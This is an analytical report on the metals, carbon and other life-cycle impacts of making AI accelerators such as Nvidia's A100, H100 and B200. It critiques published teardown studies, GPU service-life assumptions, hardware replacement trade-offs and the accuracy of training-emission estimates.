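To convert GPU-hours into quantities of metal, or into a share of the emissions from making the hardware, assessors need to know what an accelerator contains and what it took to produce it. Nvidia doesn't publish parts lists for its graphics cards, the modules that carry its GPUs, so Lees-Perasso, Ekchajzer and colleagues reconstructed the lists for eight cards by taking them apart in *Analyses de cycle de vie de GPU pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). An engineer quoted by CNRS, France's national research organisation, attributes the shortage of data on digital hardware partly to confidentiality and patents, and says the data companies do share soon goes out of date.

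### Taking an A100 apart

The most detailed public analysis covers Nvidia's A100, the chip that leaked accounts link to GPT-4. In *More than Carbon*, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) took apart broken cards from cloud companies, separating the casing, the heatsink (a metal block that draws heat away), the circuit board, the power modules that regulate voltage, and the GPU chip, a package that holds the processor and its memory.

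Life-cycle databases usually give the impact of making a chip per square centimetre of silicon, so the team needed the area of each piece. They dissolved the packaging of the smaller components in hot sulphuric acid and measured the exposed silicon with a calliper. The processor was 32.4 by 25.8 millimetres, with six memory stacks around it.

The team ground up each component group, heated it to 500 °C to burn off the plastic, and ground the residue to a fine powder. They dissolved samples in three acid mixtures because some elements, such as silicon, are hard to detect otherwise. They then identified the elements using inductively coupled plasma optical emission spectroscopy (ICP-OES), which sprays the solution into an extremely hot gas. Each element in the gas gives off light at its own wavelengths, and the brightness shows how much of it is present. The team didn't analyse the casing this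 way because most of it would have burned off.

They found 32 elements, whose masses Falk and colleagues list in *From FLOPs to Footprints*. These are the five heaviest and three others that matter below:

| Element | Mass in one A100 | Where most of it is |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,374 g | Heatsink (95%) |
| Iron | 45.5 g | Circuit board (92%) |
| Tin | 20.3 g | Heatsink (45%) and circuit board (42%) |
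| Silicon | 13.4 g | Circuit board (70%) and GPU chip (28%) |
| Nickel | 11.1 g | Heatsink (77%) |
| Chromium | 5.7 g | GPU chip (93%) |
| Silver | 0.55 g | Heatsink (78%) |
| Gold | 0.04 g | Heatsink (69%) and circuit board (24%) |

Most of the silicon is in the circuit board, probably because such boards contain glass fibre. The smallest masses are the least reliable. The heatsink column lists exactly 2.69 milligrams each of lithium, potassium and cadmium, which looks more like the instrument's detection limit than three separate measurements. *More than Carbon* attributes the card's gold mainly to the connections on the circuit board, yet its measurements put more than two thirds of the gold in the heatsink.

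### What the finished card leaves out

Making a card consumes more material than the finished card contains. Many copper mines work ore that is less than 1% copper, so 1,374 grams of newly mined copper takes well over 100 kilograms of ore. Refining loses some of the metal. Chip factories build up layers of material on a silicon wafer and etch most of each layer away, using gases and chemicals that don't remain in the product. They also discard defective chips and the edges of the wafer.

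*More than Carbon* adds a percentage to the mass of each element to account for manufacturing losses. Falk and colleagues assumed smaller losses for more expensive elements, reasoning that manufacturers waste less of them. The percentages are assumptions because only the manufacturers know the real losses. The masses in *From FLOPs to Footprints* include no such correction, so they describe what becomes waste when a card is scrapped and are a lower bound on what had to be extracted.

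### Why weight is a poor guide to damage

Falk and colleagues mark 11 of the 32 elements as toxic or hazardous during extraction and processing, and calculate that these make up 93% of the card's mass. Copper accounts for nearly all of that. The other ten weigh about 19 grams in total, a little over 1% of the card. In the same paper, they estimate that training GPT-4 required 7 tonnes of toxic material. Copper again accounts for nearly all of it, and the rest comes to less than 100 kilograms.

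A solid copper block is harmless to handle. The damage comes from mining and smelting, and from careless disposal, and to compare it with other kinds of damage one needs a life-cycle assessment. The results for the A100 look very different from a ranking by weight:

| Component | Share of the card's mass | Share of carbon from production | Share of metal depletion from production |
|---|---|---|---|
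| Heatsink | 89% | 4% | 80% |
| Circuit board | 10% | 6% | 14% |
| GPU chip, with memory | 0.9% | 82% | Under 6% |
| Power modules | 0.8% | 6% | Under 6% |

The GPU chip weighs about 13 grams but causes four fifths of the carbon emissions from making the card, because chip factories use so much energy per square centimetre of silicon. The heatsink weighs a hundred times as much and adds little to those emissions. Weight is a better guide to toxicity, since Falk and colleagues attribute 91% of the card's cancer-related production impact to the heatsink, which is 98% copper. So a material footprint in kilograms can't rank the environmental problems the hardware causes, though it is useful for estimating future scrap.

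### Counting scarcity in antimony

The usual indicator for metal depletion weights each metal by its scarcity, relative to the metal antimony. The weight depends on how fast the world extracts the metal and how much of it there is:

Weight of a metal = (yearly extraction ÷ reserves²) ÷ (the same quantity for antimony)

The total in antimony-equivalent is the sum of each metal's mass multiplied by a weighting factor. Under the factors behind these studies, a gram of gold counts as 52 grams of antimony and a gram of copper as 0.00137. The A100's 43 milligrams of gold therefore come to 2.2 grams of antimony-equivalent, more than the 1.9 grams from all of its copper.

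*More than Carbon* attributes the heatsink's 80% share of metal depletion to its copper. With these weights, however, the 30 milligrams of misplaced gold in the heatsink sample count for 1.5 grams, nearly as much as the copper's 1.8. If the gold reading is an error, the metal total for the A100 is too high, and other estimates already rely on that total.

Mistral's 660 kilograms of antimony-equivalent is a total of this kind. It measures scarcity alone and has nothing to do with pollution.

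### When manufacturing outweighs use

Life-cycle assessments usually follow an EU method with 16 impact categories. Falk and colleagues applied it to an A100 running at its rated 400 watts for three years on French electricity, and found that use caused most of the impact in 11 of the 16, including 87% of the climate impact. Manufacturing was the largest contributor in the other five:

| Impact category | Manufacturing's share |
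|---|---|
| Cancer-related toxicity | 99% |
| Depletion of minerals and metals | 85% |
| Ozone depletion | 83% |
| Other human toxicity | 57% |
| Toxicity to freshwater life | 37% |

Disposal accounts for another 35% of the freshwater toxicity, and probably more in reality, because the databases leave out illegal dumping of electronic waste.

Most of the card's climate impact comes from the electricity it uses. Running at 400 watts for three years takes about 10,500 kilowatt-hours. At the French intensity in the study, 90 grams per kilowatt-hour, that emits about 950 kilograms, compared with 141 for making, delivering and scrapping the card. Use would emit less than the hardware only if the grid emitted below 13 grams per kilowatt-hour. For GPT-4, which the study places in Iowa, use accounts for 97% of the climate impact and manufacturing for 71% of the metal depletion. According to the text,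 manufacturing contributes substantially to four impact categories for GPT-4, but according to the abstract, it dominates six.

Manufacturing contributes the most in five impact categories, and four of them, metal depletion and the three kinds of toxicity, have the weakest assessment methods. Lees-Perasso and colleagues reproduce the EU's grades for each method, in which climate change and ozone depletion get the top grade and these four get the lowest. A toxicity score also doesn't show who is exposed, so the same score could mean a high risk for one village next to a smelter or a tiny risk for millions of people.

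Environmental impacts can be compared by counting how many people's yearly shares of what the planet can sustain each one uses. On this scale, training GPT-4 used the climate budgets of 11,522 people and the mineral and metal budgets of 678. Climate change is the largest impact on this measure, but an assessment that covers only carbon misses metal depletion and cancer-related toxicity, each equal to several hundred people's budgets.

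The researchers also tested how much dismantling the card had improved their results. Using their own measurements instead of generic database values changed the card's carbon footprint by less than 2% but raised its metal depletion by 33%. The carbon figure is less certain than that small change suggests, because switching to another database for the GPU chip alone changed the chip's climate impact by around 50%. The researchers couldn't publish all of their inputs because of restrictions on the commercial databases they used.

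### What Nvidia and Google publish

Nvidia published its first product carbon footprint for an AI system in June 2025. The *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* covers a board with eight H100 accelerators and the switches that connect them. A month later Nvidia published an equivalent summary for the newer B200. The consultancy WSP did both assessments, and a third party reviewed them.

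| | H100 board | B200 board |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 24 kg | 32 kg |
| Emissions up to the factory gate | 1,312 kg | 2,274 kg |
| Emissions per accelerator | 164 kg | 284 kg |
| Share from memory | 42% | 49% |
| Share from processors and other chips | 25% | 28% |
| Share from heatsinks and other cooling parts | 18% | 12% |
| Share from assembly | 8.6% | 5.6% |

Each document is three pages long and covers only greenhouse gases. Neither gives the mass of any element, or figures for water, toxicity or metal depletion. Both leave out use and disposal, on the grounds that these vary between customers.

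Nvidia states that it collected first-hand data for components making up more than 90% of each board's weight, but in the A100 the heatsink and circuit board alone would reach that threshold, without any chips. Nvidia does list its own processors among the components with supplier data. It doesn't name memory, the largest source of emissions, although "key ICs" (integrated circuits) may include it.

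Nvidia also advertises a 24% reduction in embodied carbon from the H100 board to the B200, although emissions per board rose by 73%. The reduction is in emissions per unit of computing that a board could do in its lifetime, which fell from 0.66 grams per 10¹⁸ FLOPs for the H100 to 0.50 for the B200. The H100 figure implies a lifetime total of about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs per board. That would take about eight years of nonstop work at the chips' normal 16-bit peak, or four at the higher peak that Nvidia quotes for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

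Training usually achieves well under half of the normal peak, so the embodied carbon per useful FLOP is probably several times Nvidia's figure. The B200's 24% advantage over the H100 still holds if both boards achieve the same MFU, but it would disappear if the H100 reached 40% and the B200 only 30%.

Google's 2025 study of its TPUs is more complete in that it follows the chips from raw materials to disposal and includes the computing equipment around them. It covers five TPUs and draws mainly on Google's own data. Google reports that emissions per unit of computation, counting both manufacture and electricity, fell threefold from the TPU v4i to the v6e. Falk and colleagues call the study the most comprehensive collection of first-hand data on emissions from making AI hardware, but point out that it, too, covers only carbon. An outsider can't use it to estimate the copper or gold in a TPU.

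### Accelerators newer than the A100

Since neither company publishes what its chips contain, researchers extrapolate from the few cards that someone has dismantled. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, a study from July, did this for 174 Nvidia workstation cards released between 2013 and 2024. Their formula needs only the processor's area and the amount of memory, to which it adds a fixed amount for everything else. For the A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory:

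16 kg (processor) + 74 kg (memory) + 33 kg (everything else) = 123 kg

This is close to the 128 kilograms that *More than Carbon* gives for the card up to the factory gate. The two figures are only partly independent, because the 33 kilograms come from the same A100 analysis.

For the H100, the formula gives 225 kilograms, compared with Nvidia's 164. Morand and colleagues suggest that the two studies' different databases may explain the gap. But their figure includes 176 kilograms for 96 gigabytes of memory, and the H100s on Nvidia's board have 80 gigabytes. With 80 gigabytes, the formula gives 197 kilograms, which closes nearly half the gap.

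The study's main finding is that the carbon footprint of producing a card rose from about 50 kilograms to about 200 over the period, mostly because of added memory. Nvidia's own figures also rise from the H100 to the B200. The metal result is much weaker, because the formula gives every card almost exactly 6.05 grams of antimony-equivalent, nearly all of it a fixed amount taken from the A100. The flat trend in the study's charts therefore comes from the method and doesn't show that metal use per card has stayed constant. For the small L4 card, the ADEME assessment by Lees-Perasso and colleagues found 2.48 grams, less than half the formula's figure.

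Morand and colleagues combine the formula with sales estimates to calculate that making the Nvidia AI cards sold between October 2023 and September 2024 emitted about 700,000 tonnes (range 430,000 to 1.07 million). Their estimate ends in September 2024 because they couldn't find the processor area of the B200 and B300, which have since come to make up most sales. They left out Google's latest TPUs for similar reasons.

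Lees-Perasso and colleagues dismantled Nvidia's GH200 and analysed it element by element, but didn't assess its cooling system. The GH200, from 2023, joins an H100 to a general-purpose processor and is the newest hardware analysed this way in these studies. ADEME's *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence*, the English edition of their report, estimates the embodied emissions of the eight cards at 60 to 150 kilograms each.

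Applying the A100's composition to a B200 is risky because the hardware has changed so much. Including its share of the common board and switches, an H100 weighs 3 kilograms and a B200 weighs 4, while an A100 card alone weighs 1.5. Nvidia's figures also imply about 29 kilograms of emissions per H100 for cooling parts, six times what *More than Carbon* gives for the A100's heatsink. Neither source explains the difference, which could come from larger heatsinks containing more copper or from different assumptions about how suppliers make them.

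### Servers, networks and cooling

The teardown studies cover only the card. Lees-Perasso and colleagues exclude motherboards, racks, network equipment, cooling and the building, but warn that assessments of model training cannot leave these out because they make up a large part of the impact. They did dismantle and analyse one chassis that holds four GH200s, which provides some of the missing server data.

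Morand and colleagues note that producing eight cards has about as much impact as producing the rest of the server. Counting only the cards would therefore miss about half of the server's embodied impact, as well as any network or cooling equipment. Assessments that do include servers usually borrow figures for ordinary ones. Luccioni and colleagues, for example, used figures for a comparable HPE server in their assessment of BLOOM. The liquid-cooled racks that hold the newest accelerators differ from those servers in the parts that contain the most metal, such as cooling plates, pipes and cables. None of these studies gives an element-by-element inventory of such racks.

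## Charging a training run for the wear of its hardware

A training run takes up part of an accelerator's life, so attributing some of the accelerator's copper or gold to the run requires assuming how long accelerators last. Operators rarely publish this. In *From FLOPs to Footprints*, Falk and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 used up between 587 and 8,800 Nvidia A100 cards, depending only on the MFU and service life assumed.

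### The calculation

The method pictures a single A100 training the model alone until it wears out, when a fresh card takes over. At its peak of 312 trillion FLOPs per second, an A100 working nonstop could do 9.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs in a year. Hence:

Accelerators used up = training compute ÷ (9.8 × 10²¹ × MFU × service life in years)

This is the usual division of GPU-hours by service life, with the GPU-hours estimated from the training compute.

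For GPT-4, Falk and colleagues use the leaked scenario of 1.73 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The run uses up 8,800 cards at an MFU of 20% and a service life of one year, 1,174 at 50% and three years, and 587 at 60% and five years. Their figure of 7 tonnes of toxic material comes from a fourth case, with an MFU of 35% and a one-year life, which uses up 5,029 cards. The abstract gives "up to 7 tons" alongside the range that ends at 8,800 cards, but that many cards would contain about 12 tonnes of the same metals.

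The abstract also overstates the savings. Tripling either the MFU or the service life cuts the number of cards by two thirds, and tripling both cuts it by 89%. The abstract gives 93%, which would require a service life of five years instead of the three it mentions.

Falk and colleagues apply the method to eight other models. This table gives the two ends of their main range, with two corrections.

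| Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | Cards at 20% MFU, one year | Cards at 50% MFU, three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.73 × 10²⁵ | 8,800 | 1,174 |
| Amazon Titan | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,439 | 326 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.48 × 10²⁴ | 751 | 101 (printed as 151) |
| Llama 2 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 427 | 57 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 8.04 × 10²³ | 409 | 55 |
| BLOOM | 3.86 × 10²³ | 196 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 160 | 22 |
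| Falcon | 2.4 × 10²³ | 122 | 17 |
| Pythia | 2.16 × 10²² (printed as 10²³) | 11 | 2 |

The Pythia error is a misprint, since 11 cards is right for the smaller exponent. The Mistral error makes the paper's best-case total for all nine models, 2,740 kilograms, about 75 kilograms too high. Neither error matters much. The inputs are a bigger concern, because several of the token counts are estimates from leaks or industry convention.

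Falk and colleagues then compare the number of cards with benchmark scores and argue that returns are diminishing. By their count, GPT-4 used 31.5 times as many cards as GPT-3.5 and scored 61% higher on a test of competition mathematics, with much smaller gains on some other tests. The 31.5 figure uses an MFU of 35% for GPT-4 and 20% for GPT-3.5. At equal MFUs the ratio would be 55, the same as the ratio of their training compute. The paper also describes Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as having nearly identical budgets, although Llama 2's was 2.7 times as large. A more basic problem is that test scores can't exceed 100%, so the successor to a model that already does well has little room to improve, however many cards it uses. The comparison also covers only four models and five tests, which is weak evidence for a claim about the whole field.

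### Shares of a life, not discarded cards

The training run did not wear out 8,800 A100s, although picturing one card after another wearing out suggests that it did. Falk and colleagues correct this impression late in their paper. Assuming a two-year life, the reported run on 25,000 A100s took up about 13% of each card's working life, and the cards could then go on to other jobs.

Thirteen percent of 25,000 is about 3,250 cards, compared with 2,515 from the formula at the same two-year life and an MFU of 35%. The gap exists because the leaked hours imply an MFU nearer 27%. Dividing those hours (57 million at the midpoint) directly by the service life gives:

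| Service life, in continuous use | Cards used up | Copper in those cards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6,510 | 8.9 tonnes |
| 2 years | 3,250 | 4.5 tonnes |
| 3 years | 2,170 | 3.0 tonnes |
| 5 years | 1,300 | 1.8 tonnes |
| 6 years | 1,080 | 1.5 tonnes |
| 8 years | 810 | 1.1 tonnes |

Falk and colleagues assume that a card runs continuously for three years until it fails, whereas Morand and colleagues assume that it is in use for half of a three-year life. Both describe the card's life as three years, but each GPU-hour accounts for twice as much copper under the second assumption. Stating the life in working hours instead of calendar years avoids this confusion.

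The choice of service life greatly changes the estimate for metals but has little effect on the one for carbon. At 141 kilograms of emissions per card, the cards in the table account for between 110 and 920 tonnes, compared with Morand and colleagues' 15,000 tonnes for the whole run.

### Where the one-to-three-year figure comes from

Falk and colleagues call service lives of one, two and three years realistic. They support this with a remark by an anonymous engineer, the faults in Meta's Llama 3 run and a study of an old supercomputer.

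The remark became widely known through Shilov, who took it from an investor's social media post and warned in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* that its source could not be verified. The investor was quoting someone described as a principal architect at Google's parent company. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, found that similar screenshots from the same account came from a service that pays industry insiders to answer analysts' questions. Goedecke suspects this one did too, and points out that such work rewards people for sounding certain. The speaker's wording was tentative: after a year or two of constant heavy use, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most". Falk and colleagues cite both the investor and Shilov, but Shilov's source was the investor's post. Sayers (2026), in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*,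 was still repeating the range of one to three years in August.

Meta measured interruptions to a training run, not how long its cards lasted. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s, it counted 419 unplanned interruptions, of which it traced 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to their memory. (Shilov and Falk and colleagues both give the faulty GPUs' share as 30.1%, but 148 of 419 is 35%.) Scaled up to a year, the 220 faults come to about nine per hundred cards, and Shilov multiplies by three to reach a 27% failure rate over three years. Even if every one of those faults had destroyed a card, about three quarters of the cards would still have been working after three years, and at a constant failure rate the average card would have lasted 11 years. Meta's data therefore do not support a three-year maximum, unless cards start to fail much faster as they age.

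That reading is also wrong. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that Meta was counting interrupted jobs, not replaced cards, and that most memory errors go away once the system stops using the faulty row of memory and restarts. For replacements, Zeoli uses data from Delta, a cluster at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Its operators replaced six cards out of 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. That is 0.36% a year for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100. Six replacements are too few to fix either rate precisely, and the H100 data cover less than five months, but the rates would have to be at least ten times higher to reach 9% a year.

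The supercomputer was Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which had 18,688 Nvidia GPUs and ran from 2012 to 2019. Falk and colleagues cite an average of 2.8 years before a GPU failed and needed intervention. That average leaves out every GPU that was still working when the machine shut down. More importantly, most of the failures had a specific cause. Wang, Oral and colleagues, in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*, attribute the wave of failures from late 2015 to early 2017 mainly to a manufacturing defect. The boards contained a resistor without protection against sulphur, and corrosion eventually broke the circuit. This could happen whenever there was current on the board, even if the GPU wasn't running a job.

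Heat and heavy use also contributed to the failures on Titan. In a summary of the research, Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports that failures were more common among GPUs farther from the cold air and among those that the scheduling software kept busier. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, the paper that Falk and colleagues cite, covers more than 100,000 GPU-years and found the same dependence on cooling. The most likely explanation is that heat sped up the corrosion. If so, Titan's record shows how much cooling matters to a card with a faulty part, but it is weak evidence about an A100. Goedecke read the paper's survival curves for the best-cooled group of GPUs and found over 95% still working after three years. After six years, the share was above 90% in that group's coolest positions and above 60% in its warmest. Because this group was the best cooled, its figures don't represent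 Titan as a whole.

At the failure rates from Delta and from the pessimistic reading of Meta's data, a cluster of 25,000 cards would lose between about 20 and 590 of them in 95 days. A run like GPT-4's might actually have destroyed that many. The thousands of cards in the tables above are an accounting charge for wear.

### Wearing out and being replaced

Most cards probably leave service because their owner wants better ones. Titan was still the twelfth fastest supercomputer in the world when Oak Ridge retired it. Zeoli lists when cloud companies stopped offering older Nvidia chips, and says none of these retirements happened because the chips had stopped working. Google stopped offering its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft stopped offering V100s a year earlier, eight years after launch. These ages are counted from each chip's launch, so a card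 that Google bought two years after the launch would have been in use for only seven years.

Evidence on the A100, the card in Falk and colleagues' calculation, also points to long service. Goedecke reports that the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Both companies benefit from a reputation for durable hardware, and the contracts show only that CoreWeave expects its cards to last. But signing them would be reckless if the cards failed after three years.

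A shortage of electricity can shorten or lengthen a card's life. Goedecke gives the example of the B100, a newer Nvidia chip that supposedly draws twice the power of an A100 and does five times the work. An operator that can't get more power would do better to scrap its A100s and use the electricity for B100s. Tom's Hardware, however, lists power constraints and older buildings among the reasons old GPUs stay profitable, presumably because a hall wired for ordinary racks can't take the newest ones.

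Company accounts offer another estimate of how long chips last. A company spreads the cost of a chip over its expected useful life, so a longer life makes each year's profit look better. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a 40,000-dollar chip, which costs 10,000 dollars a year over four years and 5,000 over eight. Zeoli puts the usual figure in the big cloud companies' accounts at six years. According to company filings, from January 2025 Meta used 5.5 years for most of its servers, while Amazon cut the life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the fast pace of AI development. The investor Michael Burry argues that such periods are too long and estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about 176 billion dollars from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that software can keep old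 hardware productive.

That dispute is about how long a chip earns enough money, and Rajgopal rightly says that the continued use of old chips doesn't settle it. Their continued use comes much closer to settling what lifetime to assume in a material footprint, because a chip that earns little but keeps running still spreads its copper over more hours of work. Rajgopal reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data and wants the company to publish a table of it that investors could audit. A table of how many chips of each age are in service would also give environmental assessors the service life they now guess.

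On this evidence, five or six years is a better central assumption than three, and the one-year scenario behind both the 8,800 cards and the 7 tonnes has no good support. The evidence is weaker for the latest chips, because the H100 draws far more power than the A100 and has not been in service much longer than four years, and newer chips run even hotter.

Once a service life is agreed, the charge still has to be spread over it. Falk and colleagues charge every hour equally. *Core Hours and Carbon Credits* (2025) proposes charging more for the early years of a machine's life, as accountants often do. In its test on a scientific program, this raised the embodied carbon charged for a newer machine by 0.3 milligrams and lowered it for an older one by 0.7 milligrams. Those amounts are tiny because the program was short, but the choice of method matters for large training runs, which tend to use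 new chips. On one common accelerated schedule, the first year of a six-year life carries 6/21 of the total instead of 1/6. A run in that year would be charged 1.7 times as much, and the chip's later work, such as answering customers' questions, would be charged correspondingly less.

### When a new chip pays for itself

Replacing a working chip shortens its life, which raises the hardware charge on everything it ran, but the new chip uses less electricity for the same work. Studies disagree about how long the carbon savings take to offset the emissions from manufacturing the new hardware, and much of the disagreement comes from the embodied impact each study assumes. *SCARIF* (2024), a tool for modelling the carbon of servers, compared keeping a server and GPU from 2017 with upgrading to models from 2020. The upgrade took 4.2 to 9.8 years to break even, depending on which of four US states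 supplied the electricity, while vendors put a server's life at four years. With another tool's much lower manufacturing figure, it broke even in under a year in all four states. *CEO-DC* (2025) cites research that recommends new GPUs every two years for answering users' requests, because their efficiency at that work doubles every three years.

The most detailed test of actual hardware is *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, November 2026). They trained an image-recognition model on eight Nvidia cards released between 2015 and 2023 and measured the whole server's electricity use with a wattmeter. They then modelled a server bought in 2019 and used for training every day from 2021 to 2026. They compared keeping the original card, replacing it in 2021, replacing it in both 2021 and 2024, and replacing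 the entire server in both years.

These totals are for German electricity, in kilograms of CO₂-equivalent except for the last row. The percentages are the share of the day the original card was busy at the start.

| Workload | Keep the card | Replace once | Replace twice | Replace server and card twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 30% | 1,956 | 1,958 | 2,146 | 4,506 |
| Constant, 90% | 3,872 | 3,373 | 3,482 | 5,842 |
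| Doubling every three years, 30% | 2,844 | 2,589 | 2,704 | 5,064 |
| Doubling every three years, 90% | Too much for the card | 5,264 | 5,156 | 7,516 |
| Metal depletion, any workload | 84 g antimony-eq. | 92 g | 100 g | 308 g |

The first replacement saved carbon in two of the three cases that allow a comparison and made no difference in the third. The second replacement increased emissions for every workload except the heaviest, where it saved 2%. Metal depletion rose with each purchase, because saving electricity does not recover the copper or gold used in a new card. Replacing the card reduced water stress where the server ran, but the water stress from manufacture was at least a thousand times greater.

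López-Rauhut and colleagues count an old card's impact up to the end of 2026, rather than over a fixed service life, even if the owner retired it in 2021. They reason that the harm is done and the card could still have worked. This makes early replacement look worse than Falk and colleagues' method does. It's fair only if nobody else uses the old card, since resale would spread its impact over more work.

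How the owner used the server mattered as much as its hardware. Never updating the training software raised emissions by 23% to 35% for the constant workloads, and leaving the server on between jobs raised them by as much as 64%. Emissions rose most when the owner used each new card to do more work, rather than the same work in less time. Keeping each card busy for 90% of the day added 4.7 tonnes in Germany and 8.9 tonnes in Poland, far more than any upgrade saved. The study covers one server and excludes cooling and the building, so its break-even points can't be applied to a data centre. However, Morand and colleagues compared a decade of training runs and found that large developers also seem to use new hardware to do more work.

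### A developer that published its own material footprint

The technical report *Tucano 2 Cool* (Corrêa, Sen and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to the training of Tucano 2, a family of ten small open language models for Portuguese with up to 3.7 billion parameters. With an MFU of 60% and a three-year hardware life, the ten training runs used up 307 grams of copper, 10 of iron, 4.5 of tin, 3 of silicon and 2.5 of nickel. Tucano 2's main developer, Nicholas Kluge Corrêa of the University of Bonn, is also a co-author of *From FLOPs to Footprints*, and Sophia Falk worked on both projects.

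The report also gives parameter and token counts, so readers can check this. The runs come to about 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or about 22% of what one A100 would deliver in three years at that MFU. The same share of the card's 1,374 grams of copper is 307 grams.

The 60% MFU is probably too high. The report also lists the GPUs' energy use for each phase, and the training phases total 3,729 kilowatt-hours. Even if the A100s drew their full 400 watts, using that much energy would take about 9,300 GPU-hours, whereas the formula gives 5,900. If the energy figures cover the same runs, the average MFU was below 40% and the copper came to at least 490 grams. An MFU of 60% fits the one model the team trained from scratch, but not the later stages, where MFU is usually much lower.

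The material account also covers less than the energy account. The team used 14,400 of its 20,729 kilowatt-hours to generate synthetic training data, and some of the rest on experiments and evaluations. If all this work ran on A100s, the whole project used up about two cards' working lives, equivalent to 2.7 kilograms of copper, nearly nine times the published figure.

Nine of the ten models build on three small Qwen3 base models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Corrêa and colleagues calculate that including the training of those three would add another 105.63 kilograms of copper. The figure is right for 36 trillion tokens per model, but it assumes that Alibaba used A100s at an MFU of 60%. At 35%, it would be 181 kilograms. The calculation also attributes all of this copper to Tucano 2, although many other developers have built on the Qwen3 models. If each of them did the same, they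 would all count the same copper.

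## How far estimates miss when figures are missing

Outsiders rarely find out how wrong an estimate was, because developers seldom publish the true figure afterwards. In the few cases where both figures are available, the error ranges from a few per cent to a factor of 88.

### A test on 292 open models

Wang and colleagues made the broadest comparison while estimating the training emissions of the 5,227 Hugging Face models with more than 5,000 downloads. Their total was about 60,000 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent, plus or minus 24,000. Developers had given them little to work with. Only 18% named a type of GPU, 3.4% gave the hours of training and 1% gave the region. Just 15 models (0.3%) came with a figure for electricity use. The team sorted the models into tiers according to the available data:

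| Tier | What the developer published | How the team filled the gap | Share of estimated emissions | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardware and GPU-hours, or enough to calculate them | Multiplied through from hours to electricity to carbon | 33% | 5–15% |
| 2 | Training compute, or enough to calculate it | Used a formula fitted to Tier 1 models | 60% | 40–70% |
| 3 | A parameter count at most | Used a second formula, or the average of similar models | 7% | 90–150% |

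Where a developer hadn't named its GPU, the estimates assumed an A100 drawing 400 watts. They used a PUE of 1.2 for every model. If neither the model card nor the developer's affiliation indicated a region, they used the world average carbon intensity of 445 grams per kilowatt-hour.

Wang and colleagues then checked the method against emissions that developers had published. They found figures for 338 models, discarded 46 as unsound and compared the other 292. About 74% of the estimates fell within a factor of two of the published value and 82% within a factor of three. These shares exclude the models with the largest and smallest errors, and including them would lower the 74% to about 72%.

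A bigger weakness is that many of these estimates were not independent of the published figures. Meta publishes GPU-hours alongside its emissions, and the method uses published hours wherever it can, so for Meta's models the test mostly compares two calculations that start from the same GPU-hours. Even so, the estimate for Llama 3 70B is 1,010 tonnes against Meta's 1,900, though the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is close, at 8,176 tonnes against 8,930.

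Models with published emissions are also unlikely to resemble the rest. The 292 include Meta's Llama models, the Allen Institute's OLMo models, image generators from Stability AI and some tiny text classifiers. All are open, and their developers chose to calculate a figure. Developers of closed models usually don't publish even a parameter count, so most of those models would fall into the weakest part of Tier 3, where the only estimate is the average of similar models.

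Some of the published values are wrong. The 46 discarded models are 14% of those with a figure. Nvidia once reported 5,380 tonnes for a model with 7 billion parameters, nearly ten times the estimate for GPT-3, which is 25 times as large. Another developer reported 0.04 grams, equivalent to about one second of work by a single GPU. Errors this large are easy to catch, but a value wrong by a factor of two would have stayed in the test. A correct value can also cover less than the estimate does. The method gives 25 tonnes for BLOOM, close to the published 24.7, but the published figure leaves out 14.6 tonnes for the cluster's background power.

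In their second test, which bears more directly on missing data, Wang and colleagues hid some of what developers had disclosed about Tier 1 models and estimated the emissions again. With training compute but no hours, half the estimates were off by 57% or more, and one in ten by more than 120%. With only a parameter count, those errors rose to 99% and 192%. The paper describes the 120% as a difference of "∼1.2×", but an estimate that is 120% too high is 2.2 times the true value. The measure also understates how far off low estimates are, because an estimate can't be more than 100% too low. Estimating zero for every model would give a median error of 100%, about the same as the estimates from parameter counts.

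The errors in practice are probably even larger, because the test left in each model's chip family and grid intensity, which developers often don't publish, and the team had fitted its formulas to Tier 1 models.

### The search behind "five cars"

The best-documented miss is an estimate of emissions from a neural architecture search, in which software trains thousands of candidate model designs and keeps the best. Google used one to find a translation model called the Evolved Transformer. In 2019 Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search had emitted 626,155 pounds of CO₂-equivalent (284 tonnes), and listed this next to 126,000 pounds for an average car over its lifetime, including fuel.

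Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) recalculated the figure from Google's own records in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* and got 3.2 tonnes. Most of them worked at Google, and some had run the search, so they had the data for an accurate figure but also a motive to find a low one. However, their largest correction relies on details that Google had already published, scattered over several sections of its paper on the search.

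| Correction | Assumed in 2019 | What Google did | Error | Estimate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the models trained | Large Transformer | Smaller version | 2.3× | 122 t |
| Text processed per step | 32,768 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8× | 15.2 t |
| Chip | Nvidia P100 | Google TPU v2 | 3.3× | 4.6 t |
| PUE | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.4× | 3.2 t |
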